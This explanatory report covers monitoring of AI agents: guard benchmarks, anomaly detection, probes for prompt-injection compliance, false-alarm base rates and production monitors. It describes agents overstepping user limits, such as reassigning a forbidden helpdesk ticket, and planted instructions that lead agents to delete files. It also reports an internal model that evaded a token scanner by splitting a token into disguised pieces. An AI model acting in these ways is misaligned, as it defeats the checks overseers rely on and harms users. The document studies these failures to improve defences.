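A cue that predicts the labels may be legitimate evidence of risk rather than a flaw in the benchmark. The "INFORMATION" tag indicates that text came from outside, as indirect prompt injections do, and a tool that sends or deletes something can do more damage than one that only reads. A guard should take both cues into account, but they become a problem if it uses them instead of judging the action, for example by blocking every email an agent sends after reading a tagged document.

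Likewise, a simple rule can predict the labels even if a guard works differently. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps in AgentHarm-Traj that used the same tool and arguments but included both safe and unsafe steps, depending on the context. A guard that looked only at the tool call would give every step in a group the same score. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.92 for the unsafe steps and 0.41 for the safe ones. It gave the unsafe steps a higher average in 11 groups and the same average in five, so the tool call alone doesn't explain its decisions.

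### Testing whether a guard uses the cue

Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how often guards blocked safe steps with and without the tag, to see whether the guards' decisions depend on it. All seven guards blocked more often when the tag was present. The difference was by far the largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. It blocked 239 of 321 safe steps with the tag (74.5%) but only 2 of 547 without it (0.4%). The difference was 10.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and between 3.6 and 5.6 points for the other five.

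These comparisons can't show that the tag caused the blocking. Steps with the tag also differ from steps without it in their requests, histories and arguments, and many contain an actual injection that the agent may have ignored. A guard could be blocking those steps because of the injection rather than the tag.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore edited the steps. They chose 64 with the tag, eight safe and eight unsafe from each application, and made four altered versions of each:

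- In one version, the tag read "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT" instead of "INFORMATION".
- In another, a meaningless code replaced the tool's name, but its description and arguments stayed the same.
- A third version combined both edits.
- The last was a placebo that changed only the spacing of the data around the text.

Haiku can give different answers to the same input, so they submitted every version three times and mixed the versions together, for a total of 960 calls. The effect of an edit is the average change in the probability of blocking:

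Δ = average of [P(block edited step) − P(block original step)]

| Edit | Haiku, all 64 steps | Haiku, 32 safe steps | Luna, all 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tag | −8.33 points | −16.67 points | 0.00 points |
| Coded tool name | +11.46 points | +22.92 points | +1.04 points |
| Both | −2.60 points | −5.21 points | Not given |
| Placebo | −1.56 points | −3.13 points | +1.04 points |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. It blocked 53% of the safe steps in their original form, 36% with the new tag and 76% with coded tool names. Its accuracy on the 64 steps was 73.4% in their original form, 81.8% with the new tag and 62.0% with coded names. Benchmark developers could therefore have made the same guard look considerably better or worse by choosing different tags and names.

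After subtracting the placebo's effect, the effects of the new tag and the coded names are −6.77 and +13.02 points, and both 95% ranges exclude zero. The estimates are still imprecise (the new tag's range is −12.8 to −1.6 points), and the 64 steps are not a random sample of the benchmark.

Both edits had almost no effect on Luna, even though it had blocked safe steps with the tag more often than safe steps without it. That earlier difference therefore probably came from something other than the tag's exact wording. A compressed version of TS-Guard changed its decision on only 3 of the 64 steps when the tag changed. Haiku is sensitive to these edits, but that is weak evidence about other guards.

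Haiku's reaction also doesn't prove that it relied on an irrelevant cue. "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT" describes the source of the text more clearly than "INFORMATION", and this may have helped Haiku recognise that the agent had not followed the planted instruction. A meaningless tool name may be a legitimate reason for caution. Demirkiran and Ernstberger intended the edits to leave the safety of each step unchanged, but did not have independent reviewers check this.

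## Why an unusual trajectory need not be unsafe

A detector trained on normal data measures how far a record departs from past records. An operator who uses one as a safety monitor assumes that harmful behaviour is rare and looks different from normal behaviour. The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning, who proposed in 1987 that abnormal use of a computer could reveal security violations. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, questioned whether the assumption still held for computer networks, which researchers had been treating much like Denning's single machines.

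### Are attacks rare and different?

Attacks on networks can be common. Gates and Taylor cite one day of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, when 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses, probably to find a way in. The machines made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. A detector trained on this unfiltered traffic would treat scanning as normal. The example depends on counting scans as attacks, and Gates and Taylor note that some organisations regard them only as a nuisance.

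Unsafe behaviour by an agent can also become common, because the same model handles every run. Suppose an update makes an invoicing agent attach the full customer list to each email. Within a day, every run includes the leak, and a detector retrained on recent runs would classify it as normal.

An attack can also look like normal activity. Gates and Taylor describe a study in which researchers found a detector's blind spots and then altered an attack to fit them.

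Unusual activity can be harmless. In a 1990 study of a university department's network, the anomalies came from a flood of broadcast messages, a faulty machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, none of which was an attack. A 2005 study detected eight kinds of unusual traffic, only four of which were potentially malicious. The others included equipment outages and sudden crowds of legitimate visitors.

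Gates and Taylor present their paper as a provocation and rely on other people's measurements. They accept that Denning's premise may have been right for single machines in 1987.

### Sommer and Paxson's objections

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that intrusion detection is fundamentally different from other uses of machine learning. *Mind the Gap* (2020) lists the six difficulties they identified, the first being that machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and treats everything else as suspect. This closed-world assumption fails whenever the training data omit some normal activity.

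Another difficulty is the semantic gap. An alarm shows that something is unusual, but somebody still has to work out whether it matters to the organisation. Sommer and Paxson also pointed to the enormous variety of normal activity, the serious consequences of errors, the difficulty of sound evaluation and adversaries.

Research on logs supports the first objection. Ali and colleagues found that detectors trained on both normal and anomalous examples were significantly more accurate than those trained only on normal data. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still credits Sommer and Paxson with identifying the closed-world assumption as the central failure of anomaly-based detection. According to *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), handwritten rules remain dominant in practice for detecting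 intrusions on individual machines, although most research has been on anomaly detection and machine learning. Companies may prefer rules for other reasons, such as being able to explain each alarm.

Language models weaken two of these objections. An LLM judge can explain why an action is a problem, which narrows the semantic gap, and it doesn't need a complete catalogue of normal behaviour. Adversaries are still a threat because they can write text that the judge reads.

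### What a log label means

The labels in log datasets describe the condition of a system. They come from handwritten rules in HDFS, experts' alert tags in BGL, and faults that researchers caused deliberately in the OpenStack test by Du and colleagues.

None of these labels depends on anyone's intentions. A disk failure, for example, involves no question of purpose or permission. Attack datasets such as ADFA-U and CAShift do involve hostile intent, but the researchers know which records are attacks because they ran the attacks. Even labeling a plain failure may require information from outside the record, since a few identical HDFS sequences are labeled normal in some cases and anomalous in others.

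For agents, "anomalous" can mean several things. The TrajAD dataset of Liu and colleagues counts wasted steps as anomalies, so a high score on it does not measure safety. What counts as malicious also depends on the site. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site may forbid and a university may consider normal. With an agent, the rules can change with every request.

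### Four agent runs

Two recent studies give examples in which unusual and unsafe behaviour do not coincide. In an example from *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026), a user asks an agent for the time of the next yoga class, and the calendar contains a planted instruction to delete a file. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, called the deletion tool.

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives the other example, which is modelled on a real run. An agent is testing the security of a helpdesk website. The user allows it to read the tickets visible to one account but forbids it to change any ticket's owner. After many harmless web requests, the agent requests an address ending in `reassign-ticket?ticket_id=8105&owner=analyst`, which would transfer a hidden ticket to its own account.

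The table adds two variations on the yoga request and shows how each kind of monitor would likely respond. The normality model has learned from earlier runs, and the judge can see the user's request.

| Case | What the agent does | Normality model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual and harmless | The calendar tool fails, so the agent finds the time in a confirmation email | Flags the unfamiliar sequence | Passes it, because the search serves the request |
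| Unusual and unsafe | Reads the calendar and calls the deletion tool | Flags it if calendar questions have rarely led to deletions | Flags it, because the user did not ask for a deletion |
| Ordinary-looking and unsafe | Sends one more web request, which reassigns a ticket | Probably passes it | Flags it if it recognises what the address does |
| Attack read but resisted | Reads the planted instruction and only gives the time of the class | Passes the actions, but may flag the calendar text | Should pass the actions, but may react to the planted text |

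The normality model correctly flags the deletion only because that action is both rare and harmful. Making the model sensitive enough to catch the ticket case would cause many false alarms, because a security test constantly visits new addresses. Harmless text that looks suspicious can also fool the judge, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain found with theirs.

When an agent resists an attack, the right response depends on what the alarm is for. Stopping the agent would interrupt a task that is going well, but an operator would still want to find and remove the planted text. Pinjari and Saint-Germain, who label such runs separately, note that the benchmarks R-Judge and ATBench class them as safe, so an alarm counts as a false positive there even though the attack was real. Other attacks succeed only in part. On WASP, a test of web agents that they cite, attackers diverted agents in 17% to 86% of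 cases but fully achieved their goal in at most 16%.

### Meeting an attack and acting on it

Sinha uses "exposure" to mean that the agent has read planted content, and "commitment" to mean that the agent itself has acted unsafely. Sinha asks which of the two a monitor detects when it appears to predict unsafe actions.

The main test paired each of 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace with six attacker goals, making 240 attacked cases, and added 40 clean ones. Qwen generated the next action in each case. It called a tool that served the attacker in 141 of the attacked cases and resisted in the other 99. Each trajectory had three steps, with the action in the third, so a monitor could give at most two steps' warning.

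Sinha compared several monitors. Activation probes are simple classifiers that use the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. The centroid probe compares these numbers with the average for each class, while the logistic probe learns a weight for each number. For another monitor, a second language model writes a description of the same numbers, and the monitor classifies that description. A text baseline uses only the words and word pairs in the visible prompt.

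#### Training on all the runs

The usual approach is to train a monitor to separate unsafe runs from all others. The centroid probe trained this way flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the action, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which Qwen resisted and 18 of the 40 clean runs. A pilot with 60 cases had produced no false alarms on clean runs.

The probe and the monitor that used written descriptions had both mainly learned to recognise that an attack was present. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 for telling resisted attacks from clean runs, but only 0.672 for telling obeyed attacks from resisted ones before the action. The other monitor's AUROC was 0.817 on the first comparison and 0.556 on the second.

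#### Training only on attacked runs

Sinha then trained the monitors only on attacked runs, so they could no longer separate the classes by detecting an attack. The table gives the AUROC for predicting, before the action, whether Qwen would obey. For the results in the last column, all runs of a user task were on the same side of the split.

| Monitor | Ordinary split | Split by user task |
|---|---|---|
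| Centroid probe | 0.763 | 0.747 |
| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Visible words and word pairs | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Written descriptions of the activations | 0.570 | 0.565 |

The run therefore contains information that predicts whether the agent will obey, but probing the model's internal activity gave almost no advantage over reading the prompt. A cruder text classifier reached only 0.673 when the data were split by user task. If Sinha had used it as the only text baseline, the probes would have seemed much more valuable.

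Qwen was good at detecting attacks but poor at predicting its own behaviour. When Sinha asked it to rate the chance that an attack was present and the chance that it would comply, its AUROC was 0.985 for detecting the attack and 0.615 for predicting compliance. A developer who tested this judge only on attacked and clean runs would miss that weakness.

The better monitors still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe runs, the logistic probe flags 34% of the resisted attacks and the text baseline flags 39%. The logistic probe also transferred badly to four other attack wordings, where its AUROC fell to 0.572, compared with 0.794 for the text baseline and 0.756 for the centroid probe. Only 33 of those 160 cases were unsafe, so these AUROC figures are uncertain.

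#### Two more models

Sinha repeated the test on two other small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with two attack wordings and 480 attacked cases each.

| Model | Trained on all runs: recognises attacks | Trained on all runs: predicts obedience | Trained on attacked runs: predicts obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

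The same training method produced a different kind of monitor for each model. On Mistral, the probe ranked most clean runs as more dangerous than resisted attacks. Sinha points out that resisted attacks made up 313 of the 353 runs in Mistral's "not unsafe" class, so the probe had learned to associate them with safety. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share was almost the same for OLMo (279 of 319).

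The last column also overstates the benefit of changing the training data, because it uses the logistic probe while the other two use the centroid probe. With the centroid probe throughout, Qwen's score rises from 0.672 to 0.763, but OLMo's rises only from 0.785 to 0.792. For OLMo, nearly all of the improvement came from switching to the logistic probe.

#### Leaked prompts and mechanical labels

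Sinha also found data leakage in early versions of the experiment. To record a model's internal activity, the software gave it a prompt representing the run so far. Some of these prompts contained the proposed tool call and information about the attack, which inflated the results. Sinha discovered this by recording the settings and prompt source for every run, then removed the extra information.

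The labels are also narrow, because a run counts as unsafe only if the first tool call uses a tool on a list for that attack. Once that call is visible, a rule that looks up the tool name matches the labels perfectly, because it repeats the labelling procedure. An attack that changes only an argument, such as the address in the payroll email, would not count as unsafe. The models also generated a single action instead of completing the task, and the attackers did not adapt to the monitors.

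Attacked runs in which the agent obeyed also need to be separated from those in which it did not when a monitor learns only from normal runs. Instructions planted in a calendar are unusual, so such a monitor could distinguish attacked runs from clean ones very well without recognising which agents obeyed.

### When the user's limits decide

An agent can do something unsafe even without an attacker. Caldwell and colleagues ran agents on security-testing tasks in which the most direct way to reach the goal broke a limit the user had set. Five professional penetration testers then labelled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 runs. For each call, they had the general policy, the user's request and the full record up to that point.

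A majority of the testers judged 7.7% of the calls to be violations, but the testers disagreed about 11.9%. When Caldwell and colleagues scored each tester against the majority of the others, the average F1 was 0.78. An automated judge is unlikely to match the majority label much better than that.

They then tested eight language models as judges, giving each different amounts of information. The table shows four of the eight. Flagging every call would give an F1 of 0.14.

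| Judge | Recall, policy only | Recall, policy and request | Recall, full record | F1, policy and request | F1, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.000 | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.533 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.016 | 0.942 | 0.841 | 0.547 | 0.595 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.808 | 0.436 | 0.553 | 0.498 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.249 | 0.865 | 0.630 | 0.498 | 0.364 |

Seven of the eight judges caught almost nothing when they were not shown the request. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that a fixed policy cannot enforce limits that a user sets for one task. Their test partly guarantees this result, because the judge must deny whatever "the instruction" excludes without seeing the instruction. A fixed policy with concrete prohibitions, such as a ban on changing any record, might have caught the reassigned ticket. But it would also have blocked the same reassignment for a client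 who wanted that function tested.

A normality model can miss an action that is forbidden now but was allowed before. If the last ten clients had let the agent reassign tickets, reassigning one would look routine even when the eleventh client forbade it.

GLM-5.2 improved when given the full record, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed more than half of the violations. Its recall had already fallen to 0.428 when it received only the request and the earlier calls, so the agent's reasoning and the tool results were not the main cause. Perhaps a long series of similar calls made the next one seem ordinary. But Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once, and two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, had also generated some of the runs.

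### Fixed programs and open-ended tasks

Learning normal behaviour works best when that behaviour has few patterns. The mail program that Forrest and colleagues studied soon stopped producing new patterns, because its code allowed only certain paths. If such a program always writes a closing message, a missing one is good evidence of a fault. But an agent may skip a step because it found the answer sooner.

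An agent also has many equally good ways to do the same task. If a task requires five independent lookups, the agent can do them in 5! = 120 different orders. If it can use either of two tools for each lookup, the number of legitimate sequences rises to

2⁵ × 5! = 32 × 120 = 3,840

The runs that Caldwell and colleagues collected ranged from 6 to 170 tool calls, with a median of 38.5, although part of that spread comes from differences between the 30 tasks and the five agent models.

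A simpler representation reduces the variety among trajectories. Count vectors leave out the order of the lookups, and Deng's four letters also leave out the choice between similar tools. But the more a representation leaves out, the more likely it is to omit the detail that makes an action unsafe, such as the address in the payroll email.

Agents that follow one workflow, like the hospital and purchasing agents used to test TraceAegis, are much more like programs than other agents are. A judge can also use past runs to learn things that nobody wrote down, such as which division of the purchasing company handles which requests.

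### Anomaly scores as a review order

An anomaly score might help people choose which runs to review first, even if they can't use it to determine whether a run is unsafe. Unsafe runs only need to be more common among the runs with the highest scores than among the rest.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, encounters a planted instruction in 10 of them and obeys it in 6, about the same proportion as Qwen did. A score that detects planted text ranks those 10 runs highest. A reviewer who reads the top 10 finds all 6 unsafe runs, while one who reads 10 at random finds 0.06 on average. Sinha's first probe would be valuable here, even though it was poor at predicting obedience. The benefit hardly shows in Sinha's data because 240 of the 280 runs were attacked.

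Suppose that in six other runs the agent exceeds the user's limits through familiar-looking calls. These runs contain no planted text and may rank near the bottom. A reviewer who always starts at the top would never reach them and might conclude that they don't exist. Reviewers should therefore also check some runs at random, although they will find few violations in a small sample if violations are this rare.

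Gates and Taylor doubted that the most anomalous events are the ones administrators care about most. They recommended sorting anomalies by type so administrators could choose which types to investigate. For agents, the types could include unfamiliar tools, new outside recipients and instructions found in tool results. A reviewer could then read every run with a new outside recipient and only a sample of those with an unfamiliar tool.

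## Alarm rates, rare events and the moment of detection

Harmless runs usually far outnumber unsafe ones, so the number of alarms reviewers face depends mostly on how often the monitor flags harmless runs. This is hard to see in benchmarks because such a large share of their cases are unsafe.

### Precision when unsafe runs are rare

Let *p* be the share of runs that are unsafe, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Among *N* runs, the monitor correctly flags *prN* and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*fN*, so

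precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a company's agents complete one million runs, of which 100 are unsafe. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 of the unsafe runs but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, a precision of 0.9%.

On a benchmark where half the runs are unsafe, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.9%. Le and Zhang found the same effect when they varied the share of anomalies in HDFS.

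| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Raising recall to catch all 100 unsafe runs would increase precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument about intrusion detection in 1999 and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness.

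For half of all alarms to be true, the number of false alarms must equal the number of true ones. That means 999,900 × *f* = 90, so the false alarm rate *f* is about 0.00009, or one false alarm in every 11,000 harmless runs.

A precision of 0.9% can still be good enough for human review. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, reviewers would spend about 840 hours to find 90 of the 100 unsafe runs, while reading all million runs would take more than 83,000 hours. But a monitor that automatically stopped every flagged run would interrupt 111 harmless runs for each unsafe one.

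### Evidence for a very low false-positive rate

A test with no false alarms does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent harmless runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *f*, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − *f*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

For *f* = 0.00009, the test needs about 33,000 harmless runs with no false alarms, or about 53,000 if one occurs.

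Even a monitor with a true false alarm rate of 0.00003, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of passing such a test, because it must get through 33,000 runs without a false alarm. A perfect result on 1,000 harmless runs, more than many agent benchmarks contain, supports an upper bound of only 0.3%. At that rate, precision in the example would be 3%.

Developers can apply the monitor to 33,000 runs of ordinary traffic and label by hand only the runs it flags, since unflagged runs can't be false alarms. In the example, about three of the 33,000 would be unsafe, too few to affect the count.

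The harder condition to meet is independence. Suppose the test consists of 333 tasks with 100 runs each. If the monitor misinterprets a tool call that one task requires, it will probably flag many runs of that task, and if it accepts the call once, it will probably accept it again. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

*n*effective = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. With ρ = 0.1, the 33,300 runs are worth about 3,050 independent ones, which support a bound of only 0.1%. With ρ = 1, they are worth 333, and the bound is 0.9%.

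*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, with many such repeats, of guards that check an agent's change to a database just before it takes effect, in case someone else has altered the data since the agent read it. One guard, which checks whether the facts that make the change safe still hold, let no unsafe change through in 1,600 scripted decisions where an unguarded agent would have made one.

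Those decisions are 20 repeats each of 80 combinations of operation and hazard. Treating every decision as independent would give an upper bound of 0.2% on the guard's miss rate, while treating only the 80 combinations as independent would give 3.7%. Neither bound covers hazards outside the test conditions, and the guard missed all five additional hazards that its rules did not cover. Zheng and colleagues report the zero misses as a count, without an uncertainty range. Where they do calculate ranges, they resample whole task templates instead of single decisions, which accounts for the repetition.

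### Setting a threshold on harmless runs

Developers can set a threshold without any unsafe examples. They run the monitor on harmless validation runs, sort the scores, and set the threshold so that the share of scores above it matches the false-positive rate they will accept. With 1,000 validation runs and a target of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

The result is approximate, because ten false alarms in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The validation runs must also resemble the traffic the monitor will receive. Kale and Vishwanath's text classifier lost much of its detection rate in new applications because its threshold had been set on other applications.

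A common error is to choose the threshold on the test data. A developer who tries every threshold and reports the best result benefits from chance features of that test set. An operator can't choose a threshold this way, because nobody knows the labels of future runs.

The same applies to a monitor's prompt or rules. When the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's monitor for coding agents, it shared some successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve the monitor, and kept others back for a second test. In that test, the improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

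#### A fixed budget for false alarms

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) proposes comparing monitors by their recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. It leaves out F1 because F1 depends on the share of unsafe cases, which benchmark designers choose.

The benchmark has about 6,200 runs and covers both indirect prompt injection and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. Researchers usually test these two threats separately.

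Pramod and colleagues also measured how choosing thresholds on test data affected their results. Their main results use the best threshold that meets the 10% limit on the test set's harmless runs. When they set thresholds on separate harmless runs instead, the share of decomposition attacks that monitors flagged at the right time fell by about 0.12 on average. This is a large drop, given that the best monitor had scored only 0.50.

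Some monitors can't meet the limit at any threshold that flags runs, because too many harmless runs share the highest score. The monitors in this test rate suspicion from 1 to 10. On prompt injections, one monitor gave its highest score to 63% of harmless runs. A threshold at that score flags all of them and a higher one flags nothing, so the monitor couldn't flag any runs with a false-positive rate below 63%.

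AUROC can hide ties between unsafe and harmless runs. A monitor that gave the top score to every unsafe run and 15% of harmless ones, and lower scores to the rest, would have an AUROC of 0.925 but could not meet a 10% limit on false alarms.

A fixed limit makes comparisons between monitors fairer, but 10% is far too high for the company with a million runs. It would allow almost 100,000 false alarms, so even a monitor with perfect recall would have a precision of 0.1%. The benchmark could not test a limit of 0.009%, because it has only about 1,500 harmless runs apart from the refusals added to the decomposition attacks.

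### Ranking alarms by how likely they are to be false

Another approach is to leave the monitor unchanged and sort its alarms before people review them. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of dataset and monitor. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. These are shares of alarms, not false-positive rates, and would be much higher in traffic where unsafe runs are rare. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so raising the threshold would not have separated them.

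Yan and colleagues trained a second model to rank the monitor's alarms, with the most likely false alarms first. It learns from a small set of runs that people have verified as safe and from unlabelled alarms. The monitor flagged none of the verified runs, so they may differ from the safe runs that it does flag. A model trained only to tell verified runs from alarms would learn to reproduce the monitor's decisions, including its mistakes.

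To counter this, they shift the representations of the safe runs towards the boundary between passed and flagged runs, and reduce the training penalty on alarms that look likely to be false. Models trained this way can produce different orders, so the last step is to train several and then train a final model on the order they have in common.

The ranking had an average precision of 0.644 for finding false alarms, 5 to 17 percentage points higher than eight existing methods. A random order would score between 0.39 and 0.58, depending on the dataset and monitor, so the ranking is useful but far from perfect. Reviewers who read only the first 5% of alarms would find a third more false ones than with the best existing method. However, 5% of 510 alarms is only about 26, so the difference may be a few alarms.

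Identifying false alarms is useful when about half of all alarms are false. In the example with a million runs, 99% of alarms are false, and reviewers need help finding the 90 true ones. They could start with the alarms ranked least likely to be false, but a good average precision for false alarms does not guarantee that the true ones are concentrated there.

### Alarm rates on real agent traffic

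AI companies have published a few figures from their own monitoring. The most detailed come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has an auto mode where a classifier approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps. Fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing the current project. A fast classifier then checks the remaining calls and errs toward blocking. A slower classifier rechecks only the calls that the fast one flagged.

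Both classifiers receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot make a case to them for a dangerous action, and text planted in tool results cannot reach them directly.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The fast classifier alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40 calls. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

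With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

The precision of these blocks depends on how common dangerous calls are, which Anthropic does not report. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the fast classifier alone would have a precision of 1.1% and the full system 17%. At one in 10,000, the full system's precision would be 2%.

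These rates apply to single calls, and false alarms accumulate over a session, as they do with DeepLog. At 0.4% per call, a session with 100 checked calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false block if errors were independent. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, but that figure counts correct blocks as well as false ones.

| Monitor | Traffic | Figure | What it counts |
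|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast classifier only | 10,000 tool calls at Anthropic | 8.5% | Harmless calls blocked |
| Auto mode, full system | The same calls | 0.4% | Harmless calls blocked |
| Auto mode at Gusto | Sessions since mid-May 2026 | About 10% | Sessions with at least one block, correct or not |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | Tens of millions of coding runs | About 1,000 | Alerts of moderate severity, correct or not |

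The last row comes from the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, which reported on five months of monitoring at OpenAI. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false, they would amount to at most 0.01% of runs, close to the rate needed in the example. But many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, and the figure leaves out any less severe alerts. The monitor's recall is also unknown, because it flagged every incident that employees had reported, but employees may have missed others.

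Such a low alert rate may depend on several rounds of checking. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that precede a human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. As in auto mode, a check that uses little compute can cover all traffic, and checks that use more can then remove false alarms.

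#### Why benchmark rates differ

Harmless cases in a benchmark are often harder than ordinary traffic because researchers choose them to test a particular weakness. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, a guard that blocks whenever a record's version has changed stopped 80% of harmless cases, and one that blocks after any change in the system stopped 100%. But in each of those cases, the researchers had deliberately changed something while the agent was working. If 1% of an agent's database writes in practice happened under such conditions, the same guards would wrongly block about 0.8% and 1% of all its writes.

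The unit also matters, as it did when Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted steps and interactions separately. A rate of 0.4% per tool call isn't necessarily better than 2% per run, because a run can contain hundreds of calls.

#### How frequent prompts affect reviewers

Manual approval in Claude Code resembles a monitor that raises an alarm for almost everything. Users approve 97% of permission requests. To find out how carefully people read these requests, Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

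The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less cautious than real users. Still, the decline suggests that frequent false alarms reduce human reviewers' recall as well as taking up their time.

### Finished runs, completed steps and proposed steps

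A monitor can check a run after it ends, after each step, or before a proposed step takes effect. If an agent is about to email the payroll file to an attacker, a check before the step can keep the salaries private, while a check just after it can only prevent further damage, such as a second email.

| Time of the check | Information available | What an alarm can prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
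|---|---|---|---|
| After the run | The whole run | Similar failures in later runs | A reviewer's time |
| After a step | The run so far, including the step's result | Later steps | An interrupted task |
| Before a step | The run so far and the proposed call | That step and later ones | A blocked or delayed action |

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitoring service for developers that runs alongside the agent without delaying its actions. An action may therefore be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. An alert marked "paused" confirms that the service registered a block but does not confirm that the agent stopped. A flag also does not prove that the agent acted against its instructions.

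Checking before each step can prevent harm, but some dangerous plans are visible only across several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the complete token did not appear in one place before then.

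OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it. The user can resume the run if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, but has not published the monitor's false-alarm rate.

Auto mode makes false alarms less disruptive in a different way. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent why, and the agent can look for a safer approach. It asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, which makes a rate of 0.4% per call tolerable in long sessions.

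#### Scoring the time of the first alarm

Most benchmarks give a monitor full credit for flagging an unsafe run at any point. Pramod and colleagues also measure whether the first alarm comes at a useful time. They define a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends with the tool call that carries out the attacker's goal.

In one example, an agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14 and at message 25 commits to sending it. It then collects the passwords, logs in, steals data and, at message 68, sends the data to the attacker. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68, and an alarm outside it gets no credit.

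The next table shows results for four monitors, all using the language model Gemma 4. The false-positive rate is at most 10% throughout.

| What the monitor does | Decomposition attacks flagged | Flagged in the window | Injections flagged | Flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything, judges overall intent | 96% | 17% | Cannot meet the limit | – |
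| Reads everything, judges the agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracts passages, then scores them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that caught the most decomposition attacks had the worst timing. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often while the agent was taking preparatory steps that caused no direct harm.

Some early alarms are justified. An operator might want an alarm at message 14, when the agent drafts the email. Of 21 early alarms that Pramod and colleagues inspected, only one came before any harmful content had appeared. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the monitors' timing scores by 0.14 to 0.27.

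The start of the window is uncertain for decomposition attacks because a language model labelled it. When a different model labelled 40 of the runs, the two models chose the same message in 67.5% of them.

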